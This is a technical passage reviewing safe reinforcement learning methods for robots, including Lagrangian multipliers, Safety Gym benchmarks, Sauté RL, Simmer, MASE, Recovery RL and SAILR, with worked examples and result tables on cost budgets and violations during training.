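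Suppose also that a shortcut through a hazard earns the robot 0.6 more reward than a detour and incurs one unit of cost. At a weight of 0.50, the shortcut is worth 0.10 more than the detour, and at 0.65 it is worth 0.05 less, so the policy starts to learn the detour. If the average cost then drops to 20, the weight falls by 0.05 to 0.60, where the two routes are worth the same. In the ideal case, the weight settles where the average cost is exactly 25.

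Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training. They argue that a constraint that applies throughout training solves both problems, but a multiplier only partly enforces such a constraint. The multiplier rises after the agent has exceeded the budget, and the policy changes only after further updates. This delay can also make the cost oscillate, because the multiplier accumulates past violations and stays high for a while after the policy has become safe.

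Tomilin and colleagues measured these overshoots for four methods. On the humanoid speed-limit task at the lowest difficulty, all four ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training. A refined multiplier, PPOPID, also reacts to the size of the current violation and to whether the cost is rising or falling. On every task where either PPOPID or the ordinary multiplier exceeded the budget during training, PPOPID exceeded it less.

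### Who gets the cost function right?

Some researchers doubt that constraints help with the wider problem of making an agent do what its users intend. A badly written cost can lead to unsafe behaviour, just as a badly written reward can, so in their view splitting the specification in two only moves the problem from the reward to the cost.

Ray and colleagues reply that a designer need not write the cost by hand. Techniques for learning a reward from human data can also learn a cost, and later methods do so from evaluators' judgements. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs are easier to learn than a complete description of good behaviour, because separating what an agent should do from what it should not do narrows the search, and that a learned cost would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. For example, a cost for hitting a person applies whatever a robot is building,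 while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

This answers the claim that constraints are useless, but it doesn't remove the specification problem, because the person who labels the data can also overlook a danger. The rule against hitting people may transfer perfectly to a factory with different lighting, while the learned function that detects such collisions fails there. Ray and colleagues did not test either conjecture. They suggested using Safety Gym to study changes of task under the same safety requirements, where an agent might forget its safe habits while learning the new task.

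### The 2019 benchmark

The benchmark combines three robots with three tasks. Point is a simple robot that turns and moves in a plane, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target. Each combination has two constrained levels, the second with many more dangerous objects, for a total of 18 environments. Nine more environments have no dangerous objects and are for debugging. The layout changes at random before every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

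An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25, which allows the robot to be unsafe in 2.5% of steps on average. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo for 100 million steps. Ray and colleagues recorded the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of the training run divided by its number of steps and so shows failures during training. A run of 10 million steps that averages exactly the budgeted cost per episode has a cost rate of 0.025, or 250,000 unsafe steps.

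"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares two unconstrained algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions of each that use a Lagrange multiplier, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy, because its estimates of the effects are reliable only for small changes. PPO has a similar effect with simpler calculations. CPO, which Achiam and others published in 2017, adds a cost limit to TRPO's limit on policy changes. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among nearby policies that satisfy the cost limit. It calculates the weight on the cost from scratch at each update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries its weight over from one update to the next.

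The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" is how far the final average cost exceeds the budget.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

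Ray and colleagues concluded that the Lagrangian methods beat CPO, contrary to the 2017 paper. This ranking depends on their rule that any agent within the budget ranks above any agent that exceeds it. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but it had 59% of the excess cost of an algorithm that ignored safety. They attribute CPO's excess cost to approximation errors in its updates, which matter more in these environments than in the simpler ones where earlier researchers had tested it.

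The comparison also has limits. The 2019 version of CPO left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 experiments had added to the cost as an earlier warning. Ray and colleagues tuned all the algorithms by hand and ran each only three times per environment. The winning methods learned almost nothing useful for the Doggo robot. PPO with a multiplier scored 0.00 and TRPO with a multiplier scored 0.05, although ordinary PPO taught the robot to walk.

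### Costs that grow with the violation

CRAX follows Safety Gym's design but runs thousands of simulations in parallel. Tomilin and colleagues could therefore train each agent for 500 million steps and repeat most experiments with ten random starting points, or seeds. They estimate that their full evaluation took two weeks and would have taken almost a year on Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. They also found that the margin of error for a typical score was about 40% of the score with three seeds and 22% with five. The three seeds used in 2019 therefore give only a rough estimate of performance in a single environment, although averaging over 18 environments helps.

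Some of CRAX's costs are binary, such as those for touching the floor with a forbidden foot or leaving the permitted area. Others grow with the size of the violation. In the most common kind of hazard zone, the cost rises linearly from 0 at the edge to its maximum at the centre. In a walking task, the corresponding cost is squared, so a foot halfway to the centre of a zone incurs a quarter of the maximum, and a foot just inside the edge incurs almost nothing. Another cost is proportional to how far a humanoid robot rises above an imaginary low ceiling.

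For the speed-limit task, CRAX includes both a binary cost and one proportional to the excess speed. The two forms permit different behaviour. At the highest difficulty the humanoid's limit is 0.71 m/s, an episode lasts up to 2,000 steps and the budget is 25. Suppose both costs have a weight of 1, and the humanoid obeys the limit except as stated:

| Behaviour | Binary cost | Graded cost |
|---|---|---|
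| 0.01 m/s too fast at all 2,000 steps | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1.41 m/s for 30 steps | 30 | 21 |
| 3.00 m/s for 20 steps | 20 | 46 |

The graded cost permits the first two behaviours and forbids the third, while the binary cost does the reverse. The graded cost is closer to the harm if the danger is a fall at high speed, but the binary cost may be closer if the limit is a legal one.

A graded cost should also make learning easier. Tomilin and colleagues use the binary form by default and do not compare the two, so we can't tell from their results how much the extra information helps.

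A designer who grades the cost also has to choose a shape, weight and budget that suit one another. Tomilin and colleagues used a budget of 25 for every task. At the lowest difficulty, ordinary PPO, which ignores safety, had an average cost of 1,153 on the humanoid speed-limit task, but only 20 on the low-ceiling task and 15 on the walking task. The last two tasks have graded costs, and the budget did not constrain the agent in either.

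Across eight tasks at three difficulties, PPO with a multiplier had an average cost below 25 in 23 of 24 cases, more than any other method. But it achieved the highest reward among the safe methods in only two cases. P3O, which raises a penalty whenever the cost is too high, had the highest reward in eight, and FOCOPS in six. FOCOPS solves nearly the same update problem as CPO with simpler calculations. Tomilin and colleagues did not test CPO itself, but the ranking suggests that the 2019 result does not apply to CPO's approach in general.

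P3O was within the budget in 71% of cases and FOCOPS in 83%, though most of their misses were small. P3O's average cost never exceeded 29, and a cost of 25.2 counted as a failure. Results also depended on the tuning of an ordinary PPO setting that limits how much each update changes the policy. Reducing this limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the multiplier method's reward on the easiest pushing task from 25 to 81, well above that of FOCOPS, and hardly changed the cost.

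An exact cost signal is of limited use to an agent that cannot detect dangers well. When agents had to learn from camera images instead of the usual sensor readings, they earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the cost budget. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, even without a constraint.

### Aiming for zero

A budget of 25 makes sense for battery use or wear, but not for collisions with people. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that for such harms, a positive budget turns part of the safety requirement into a setting to tune. They want the agent to incur no cost, but they accept violations during training because they assume training takes place in simulation.

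Setting the budget to zero in an existing algorithm tends to work badly. A nonnegative cost can never fall below that budget, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If it starts low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, the agent stays overly cautious. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues add, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, that one mistake in an episode of thousands of steps is enough to break a limit near zero, and that the episode's total does not show which action to change. They instead limit the predicted future cost at every state the agent visits. With a binary cost, they set this limit at 0.1, which they say makes the agent look at least 100 steps ahead.

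CPO has a different problem, which comes from its recovery step. When no nearby policy satisfies the cost limit, this step reduces the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward. Wagner and colleagues give a small example, simplified here, in which a door leads to a room where one action earns a reward and another is dangerous. The best policy enters and always takes the safe action. An untrained policy sometimes takes the dangerous one, and it can reduce its expected cost either by taking that action less often or by entering less often. CPO's recovery step never makes the agent more likely to enter, so the final policy enters no more often than the untrained one did.

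Each SB-TRPO update requires only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction. Suppose the current policy has a cost of 40 and the safest nearby policy has a cost of 32. With the fraction set to 0.75, as in the main experiments, the next policy must have a cost of 34 or less, and SB-TRPO looks for the one with the highest reward among such policies. This lets the agent in the room example keep entering the room while it learns to behave safely there. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version with finitely many states and actions converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

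The practical version was tested on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of zero for all competing methods. The table gives the average reward and the share of episodes without cost.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 (99%) | 0.96 (99%) | 13 (81%) |
| Point Push | 0.43 (79%) | −1.6 (77%) | −0.65 (78%) |
| Car Push | 0.53 (71%) | −1.4 (93%) | −0.21 (89%) |
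| Point Goal | 2.4 (68%) | −1.5 (86%) | 0.11 (79%) |
| Car Goal | 2.1 (66%) | −0.89 (82%) | 0.29 (75%) |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 (100%) | 880 (100%) | 160 (60%) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 49 (98%) | −3.8 (99%) | 21 (33%) |

With a budget of zero, CPO is often the safer method but fails at the task, whereas in 2019, with a budget of 25, it earned a good reward but broke the limit. SB-TRPO combines safety with useful behaviour more consistently, but on the four Push and Goal tasks 21% to 34% of its episodes still contain a violation, and its average costs range from 8 to 18. No method came close to perfect safety on these tasks, which Wagner and colleagues attribute partly to cost signals that are too rare and estimates that are too noisy. They recommend adding other safeguards before using such a policy.

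The Point Goal result also shows how lenient the standard budget of 25 is. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would satisfy it, even though about one episode in three is unsafe. The other episodes have no cost, so the unsafe ones must average about 56.

### What the total hides

Even within one episode, the same total cost can result from more or less dangerous behavior. With a binary cost, a robot that crosses a hot area eight times for one second each incurs the same total as one that stays there for eight seconds, though the first may cool down between visits and the second may overheat.

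Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that separates these cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide it by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes that the agent collects, and average over batches:

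$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big]$$

Here D is a batch, m_τ is the longest run of unsafe steps in episode τ, and l_τ is the episode's length. Eckel and colleagues illustrate the measure with two paths that have similar total costs, but one contains eight unsafe steps in a row and the other no more than three. If both episodes last 50 steps, the measure is 0.16 for the first and 0.06 for the second. They calculate it separately for each third of training so that the average doesn't hide unsafe behavior early on.

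They tested EMCC in Circle2D, a simple environment of their own where the point with the highest reward lies inside a forbidden region. On the hardest level, CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, equivalent to runs of 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a 50-step episode. WCSAC's was higher even though the comparison favours it. EMCC takes the worst episode in each batch, and WCSAC collects one episode per batch while CPO collects ten. WCSAC still ended training with the safer policy, which had almost no cost, while CPO's averaged 8.3 against a budget of 5.

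Dividing by episode length also corrects for the lower total costs that shorter episodes can have. In a task where a one-legged robot has to obey a speed limit, an episode ends when the robot falls. Early in training, TRPO with a multiplier had lower total costs than a competing algorithm, SAC-LB, partly because its episodes were much shorter. But its EMCC was higher, 0.85 compared with 0.76, because it spent a larger part of each episode in one long violation.

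EMCC can also be misleading. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO with a multiplier drove straight through the forbidden region to the point with the highest reward. It had some of the lowest EMCC values late in training, about 0.2, because the direct route needs only about nine unsafe steps. The violation was clear from its total cost of about 9, well above the budget of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC and total cost together. When the cost is binary, neither measures how severe a violation is, and an agent trained only on total cost has no reason to prefer several short violations to one long one.

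## Sauté RL: turning a cumulative cost into a state constraint

The average cost can stay within the budget even if a few episodes among many harmless ones are very unsafe. To keep every episode within the limit, the agent has to track how much cost it has already incurred. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), whose name stands for "safety augmented", therefore adds the remaining budget to the state. The limit on total cost can then be checked from a single state. Geibel and Wysotzki did the reverse when they turned error states into a cost.

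### The remaining budget

The remaining budget, z, starts at d. After each step the agent subtracts the cost and divides by γ_c, the discount factor of the cost:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

The enlarged state is the pair (s, z), and it is unsafe when z is negative.

Without a discount, z is simply d minus the costs so far. Because no cost is negative, z can fall or stay level but never rise. If the total exceeds the budget, z turns negative at some step and stays negative until the end. If the total stays within the budget, z is never negative. Therefore

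$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z_t \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } t = 1, \dots, T+1$$

This would not hold if costs could be negative. With a budget of 25, a robot that incurs a cost of 30 and later receives a credit of 10 ends within budget at 20, even though z fell to −5 along the way.

With a discount, later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. If d = 25 and γ_c = 0.99, an agent that incurs no cost for 100 steps has z = 25/0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 68, and could incur a cost of 68 at that step without exceeding the budget. Dividing by γ_c at each step also keeps the update rule the same throughout, so the next z depends only on the current z and the current cost, and the problem remains a Markov decision process. Sootla and colleagues did not discount the cost in their Sauté experiments.

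### The same place with 5 units left and with none

Suppose a Safety Gym robot has a budget of 25 and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a hazard circle. After 20 unsafe steps, its remaining budget z is 5. It then reaches another circle that takes five steps to cross. It may cross, because z would fall only to 0. If the robot had already used all 25 units, its first step in the circle would bring z to −1 and exceed the budget, even with the same position, speed and circle.

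An unsafe-state label on the physical state alone cannot represent this difference. Labeling the circle unsafe denies the robot the 25 steps that the budget allows, while leaving it unlabeled lets the robot stay there for the whole episode. A label on the pair (s, z) works, and nobody has to supply it by hand because it can be computed by subtracting the costs from the budget.

The enlarged state space also has unrecoverable states that satisfy z ≥ 0. One example is the state of a robot with z = 5 that needs six more unsafe steps to leave a large circle.

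### A limit on each step

The same condition can be written as a limit on the next cost. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le z_t \quad \text{at every step}$$

so that no step may cost more than what remains. They prefer this form because an algorithm can check it one action at a time, whereas an estimate of the total depends on everything the policy does later.

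In their survey, Wachi and colleagues also convert a limit on the *average* total cost, by comparing the expected cost at each step with the expected remaining budget. This conversion is weaker than it looks because the expected remaining budget depends on the policy, and no fixed list of per-step limits is equivalent to the original limit. Suppose an episode has two steps, each step costs 0 or 1, and the expected total may not exceed 1. A policy may incur its cost at either step, so both per-step limits must be at least 1. But those limits also allow a policy that incurs a cost at both steps, for a total of 2. A limit on the total cost of each individual episode avoids this problem, because the agent can observe its actual remaining budget.

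### The reshaped reward

Sauté RL enforces the state constraint through the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } z < 0\end{cases}$$

Here n is a large number. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the task, with no Lagrange multiplier to adjust. The method takes little engineering work. Sootla and colleagues wrote a wrapper around the simulator that updates z, appends it to the observation and changes the reward.

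In Sauté RL, every action earns −n once the agent has overspent its budget. The paper proves that if n were infinite, and some policy could still avoid an infinite penalty, the best policy would keep to the budget with probability one and earn the highest reward of all policies that do so. It also proves that the best achievable value for a finite n approaches that of the infinite case as n grows. But a finite n is still the kind of penalty that Geibel and Wysotzki objected to, because the best policy may include a small chance of overspending if the extra reward is large enough. And since every action after overspending earns the same −n, the agent has no reason to keep the rest of the violation short.

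In practice, n cannot be arbitrarily large. On a double-pendulum balancing task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some of them returned at values of 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, because the ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even with n = 0, the agent loses all further reward once it exceeds the budget of 40, which is already a deterrent, and the 95th percentile of the cost was 39.7.

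### What a limit on every episode costs

With a budget of 25, a policy that spends 250 steps in hazards in one episode out of ten and none in the others has an average cost of exactly 25, but it violates Sauté RL's constraint because one episode exceeds the budget. Any policy that keeps every episode within the budget also keeps the average within it, so this stricter constraint cannot raise the best possible reward and may lower it.

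*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) illustrates the loss with three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. If every episode must stay within the limit, only the third route is allowed, and the reward is 3. If only the average cost must stay within it, a policy can take each expensive route in one episode out of ten, earning 4 on average at an average cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8, which does not match its own figures). It could also take an expensive route in half of all episodes, for an average reward of 5.5.

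Their alternative also adds the accumulated cost to the state, but it applies a penalty of λ times the episode's total cost if that total exceeds the limit, so a long violation is penalized more than a short one. They prove that when λ is above a certain value, the best policy keeps the average cost within the limit, and that an infinite λ keeps every episode's cost within it. The designer can choose a value in between, but has to find a suitable one by trial.

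Limiting the cost of every episode also requires a route within the limit from every starting position. Some of Safety Gym's random layouts may have no such route, so Sootla and colleagues used a version with a hazard in a fixed place. Sauté RL gives the agent one more input for each constraint, and they expect this to increase the training data needed.

### Sauté RL in experiments

Sootla and colleagues applied the wrapper to PPO, TRPO and SAC on a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright. The cost is highest at 25 degrees from upright and decreases on both sides. They trained each algorithm five times and tested each policy in 100 episodes. The Sauté versions stayed within the budget of 30 in every episode, while CPO and the versions with a multiplier exceeded it in some. Zero violations in 500 episodes is good evidence of a low failure rate, but it would not be surprising if the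 true rate were half a percent, so it doesn't establish safety with probability one.

On the double pendulum, CPO and TRPO with a multiplier met the average limit by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others. In the same experiment, an agent trained with the same penalty but without z in its state left much of its budget unused and earned less reward than one that observed z. On the single pendulum, removing z made little difference because all test episodes began near the same position, so z was similar across episodes at each time step.

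The next table shows results for the Point robot in the fixed-hazard task, with a budget of 20. Sootla and colleagues took these figures from training episodes. "Worst-case TRPO" limits the average cost over the worst episodes instead of over all episodes.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
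| TRPO with multiplier | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| Worst-case TRPO | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first three methods, at least one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more, over twice the budget. However, unconstrained TRPO already met the average constraint, with a mean cost below 20, so CPO and the multiplier method had nothing to correct. The comparison therefore shows how different the two constraints are, but it gives little evidence about which algorithm enforces its own constraint better. Sauté TRPO earned about 6% less reward than TRPO with a multiplier. At most 1% of its episodes incurred any cost, but its mean cost was 0.2, so those episodes must have averaged about 20 or more.

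One practical advantage is that the budget is now an input. Sootla and colleagues trained a single policy for the double pendulum with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it satisfied the constraint without retraining when they set the budget to 40, 60 or 80 at test time. Policies trained only with a budget of 60 also did well at 40 and 80, though a few episodes exceeded the budget.

### Simmer: starting with a small budget

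Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, because the agent learns the consequences of overspending by overspending. The survey by Wachi and colleagues therefore lists it among the methods with a guarantee only after convergence. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues followed Sauté RL with Simmer, which tries to reduce these violations by starting with a strict budget and relaxing it. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets produced smaller bursts of cost early in training (*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, 2022).

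On six Safety Gym tasks with an average limit, Simmer raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. It reduced the cost rate during training by 22% to 30% compared with PID Lagrangian, a refined multiplier method that had a budget of 25 throughout. On the Point robot's Goal task, the cost rate was 0.0177 per step instead of 0.0251, and the final reward was 25.2 instead of 26.2. The Car robot lost more reward on the same task, 24.0 against 27.5, but did slightly better on two others.

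Most of this reduction probably comes directly from the smaller budgets. If the agent spends equal time at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25, its average budget is 17.5 per 1,000-step episode, or 0.0175 per step, which is almost exactly the measured rate. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more training data because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies.

To enforce the limit on every episode, they tested two ways of adjusting the budget automatically. One is a feedback controller that lowers the budget when recent costs are too high, and the other learns when to move up or down a list of budgets. Both reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, but only on the single pendulum, and an initial burst of violations remained. They consider that burst unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment.

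Sootla and colleagues also argue that the agent should observe z even when the limit applies only to the average cost. With z in the state, PPO with a multiplier learned the pendulum task with almost no violations of the average limit, whereas the same method without z had trouble converging at the same settings. This is evidence that z helps learning, but they also make the stronger claim that the best policy must depend on z, which is not true for average limits in general. Average reward and average cost depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state at each time step. A policy that observes the state and time step, and can randomize its actions, can reproduce those frequencies without remembering past costs.

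### MASE: stopping before the budget runs out

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to avoid violations during training as well. Their method, MASE, predicts the cost of each action before the agent takes it. In the practical version, a Gaussian process makes these predictions. This is a statistical model that infers the cost of an untried action from similar ones and gives a margin of error. MASE permits an action only if the predicted cost plus the margin, capped at 1, is no more than the remaining budget. For example, an action with a predicted cost of 0.1 and a margin of 0.3 is permitted only if the remaining budget is at least 0.4.

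If no action passes, MASE makes an emergency stop, which returns the agent to its starting state, and penalises the action that led to the stop. The penalty is larger when the prediction is more certain, because early in training the model may trigger a stop when a safe action still exists.

Wachi and colleagues compared MASE with Sauté RL on fixed-hazard versions of the Goal task for the Point and Car robots, with a budget of 20 and a binary cost. Sauté RL was much safer than CPO and TRPO with a multiplier, but it exceeded the budget in some training episodes, and its reward dropped considerably during training. MASE stayed within the budget in every episode and learned a good policy from less data. But after longer training on the Car task, its reward was lower than that of the other methods.

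The predictor probably contributed less to this result than the stops did. No cost exceeds 1, so the rule permits every action while at least one unit of budget remains, and the prediction matters only after that. The guarantee also assumes a smooth cost function, but a binary cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. An older method that ends the episode just after a violation learned about as fast as MASE but violated the limit in most episodes.

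Sauté RL had no emergency stop, while MASE had one and used it often. Wachi and colleagues counted stops in 154 of 500 episodes for the Point robot and 397 of 500 for the Car. In the last 100 episodes, the counts were 24 for the Point and 46 for the Car. Resetting after a stop takes no effort in a simulator, but someone may have to carry a real robot back to the start, and no emergency stop works for a car in an unrecoverable state.

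## Recovery RL and SAILR: learning from failures which states lead to danger

An intervention can prevent a failure only if it happens before the agent enters an unrecoverable state. If the labels mark only the failure itself, the agent needs a way to predict the danger earlier. Recovery RL and SAILR both estimate how dangerous an action is before the agent takes it, and replace it with another if the danger is too great.

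### Passing a warning back from the failure

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use an indicator cost, because a designer can provide it more easily than a graded one, and end the episode at the first violation. The early warning comes from a safety critic, which predicts the discounted probability of a future failure. For every recorded step, training moves the critic's prediction Q̂(s_t, a_t) towards a target:

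$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is unsafe}\\ \gamma\,\hat Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here γ is the discount factor for risk, and a_{t+1} is an action the current policy would choose in the next state. Nobody has to label the states before the failure, because the critic's prediction for the next state supplies their target.

Take a chain of four states in which the agent always moves to the next one, and state 4 is the failure. Let γ be 0.9 and all predictions start at 0. In each pass, the critic replaces every prediction with the target calculated from the previous pass's predictions.

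| Pass | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 (failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The warning moves back one state per pass. If the critic used each step only once, in the order it happened, the agent would have to fail four times before the warning reached state 1. Algorithms of this kind therefore store past steps and train on them repeatedly, so one failure is enough in this chain. A neural network needs many more than four passes because each update moves its predictions only part of the way to their targets.

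If state 2 also has an exit to safety, taking the exit has a risk of 0 and moving on has a risk of 0.81. When the policy chooses each half of the time, the risk of moving from state 1 to state 2 is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0) ≈ 0.36. When the policy always takes the exit, that risk is 0. State 3 has no exit, so it is unrecoverable and its risk stays at 0.9 under every policy. The critic therefore has to revise its predictions for recoverable states as the policy changes.

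The discount also combines how likely a failure is with how soon it will come. With a discount of 0.9, a prediction of 0.729 can mean a certain failure in three steps or an 81% chance of failure in the next step. Without a discount, the prediction is the probability of ever failing, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's proof, but a distant failure then raises it as much as an imminent one.

### Recovery RL

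Recovery RL trains two policies: a task policy that learns only to earn reward, and a recovery policy that learns only to lower the critic's prediction. At each step the task policy proposes an action. The agent takes that action if the critic's prediction for it is at or below a threshold, and otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action. In the chain with the exit, a threshold of 0.4 would let the agent move from state 1 to state 2 but not on to state 3.

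The task policy must also learn that some of its proposed actions won't help it complete the task. Suppose it proposes pushing a block and the recovery policy backs the arm away. The algorithm records the proposed push with the outcome of backing away, so the task policy learns that pushing in this situation gains it nothing. When Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the action the robot took instead of the proposed one, the agent rarely completed its task. Because the task policy learns with this protection in place, the critic and the recovery policy must stay on after training.

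With an untrained critic, the agent would fail many times before the critic's predictions of danger became useful. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore pretrained the critic and the recovery policy on recordings of deliberate failures. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at different points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the two block tasks, where a simulated gripper has to lift a red block without toppling any block, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added random disturbances once it was close.

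| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Block lifting | 20,000 | 363 |
| Block lifting beside a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

This preparation mattered more than what the critic learned later. In the block-lifting task without the moving arm, performance fell sharply when the researchers left out the recordings, and much less when they kept them but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during training. A sample of 1,000 recorded steps was nearly as useful as all 20,000. If violations were as common in the sample as in the full set, it contained only about 18.

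The last task in the table used a physical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. Using only camera images, the agent had to bring the tip of a delicate surgical arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. To produce even a yes-or-no label, the researchers had to train a separate neural network to detect collisions from the robot's readings and joint positions.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by dividing the number of successes during training by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in the simulated tasks. On the surgical robot, it was 3 times that of the next best, but the only other methods tested there were an unconstrained agent and one with a Lagrange multiplier. Most of the other methods in simulation used the same critic and recordings to train a single policy for both reward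 and safety, so the results are good evidence for using separate policies for reward and safety.

The ratio exaggerates small differences when failures are rare. An agent with 99 successes and 4 violations scores 100/5 = 20, while one with 99 successes and no violations scores 100. The ratio also leaves out the violations in the recordings, although those would happen on a real robot too.

The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. The recovery policy was already in control in 83% to 86% of violations in the maze and at least 95% in the simpler block-lifting task. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy responded badly. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

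The settings suggest one reason for late warnings. In the maze, the risk discount was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.15. A failure that is certain to happen in three steps has a risk of 0.5³ = 0.125, which is below the threshold, so the recovery policy takes over only when the failure is two steps away. Across all the tasks, the same calculation gives warnings of two to eight steps. The car in the braking example needs up to 19 steps to stop, so it would hit the wall. A higher discount factor gives earlier warnings, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, the predicted risk spread over so much of the map that the critic barely distinguished safe states from dangerous ones.

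### SAILR

SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, requires more prior knowledge. The designer must know exactly which states are unsafe and supply a backup policy that is probably safe from the starting state. The backup policy doesn't have to be good at the task. For a small robot moving in two dimensions, it brakes until the robot stops.

For each proposed action, SAILR estimates the risk of failure if the agent takes that action and then hands over to the backup policy, much as Hans and colleagues did for their gas turbine. It compares this with the risk of using the backup policy straight away, and overrides the proposal if

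$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where μ is the backup policy, Q̄ is the estimated risk and η is the extra risk that the designer tolerates.

Recovery RL uses only the risk of the proposed action, while SAILR compares that risk with the backup policy's. Suppose the proposed action leads to failure 85% of the time and the backup policy 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.3, Recovery RL would override the action, while SAILR would allow it because the backup is no safer. If the two risks are 20% and 1%, Recovery RL would allow the action, but SAILR with a tolerance of 0.08 would override it. Wagener and colleagues argue that thresholds on the risk itself can be too cautious where the backup policy wouldn't help.

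When SAILR overrides an action, the backup policy takes control of the robot, but the learning algorithm records the end of an episode and a penalty. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn to avoid overrides. If it succeeds, the finished policy needs neither the backup nor the risk estimates, which helps when the estimates depend on a simulator or on computing power that the robot won't have after deployment.

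Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on the finished policy's risk. In slightly simplified form, it is

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; \bar Q(\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

where Q̄(μ) is the estimated risk of following the backup policy from the start, σ allows for errors in the risk estimates, and ε measures how far the policy falls short of the best one for the modified training problem. Risk here means the discounted average of failure probabilities that their cost measures. The division by 1 − γ is there because the agent may accept a little extra risk at every step. If σ, η and ε are all zero, the agent is at least as safe as its backup.

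Otherwise the limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful. The experiments used γ = 0.99, which multiplies any tolerance by 100. One version of SAILR used a tolerance of η = 0.08, which adds 8 to the limit on a probability that can't exceed 1. Even a tolerance of 0.001 adds ten percentage points.

A second result shows that if the best policy would trigger an override with probability P, SAILR loses at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε in total reward. For γ = 0.99 and P = 0.01, the first term is 2, out of a highest possible total of 100.

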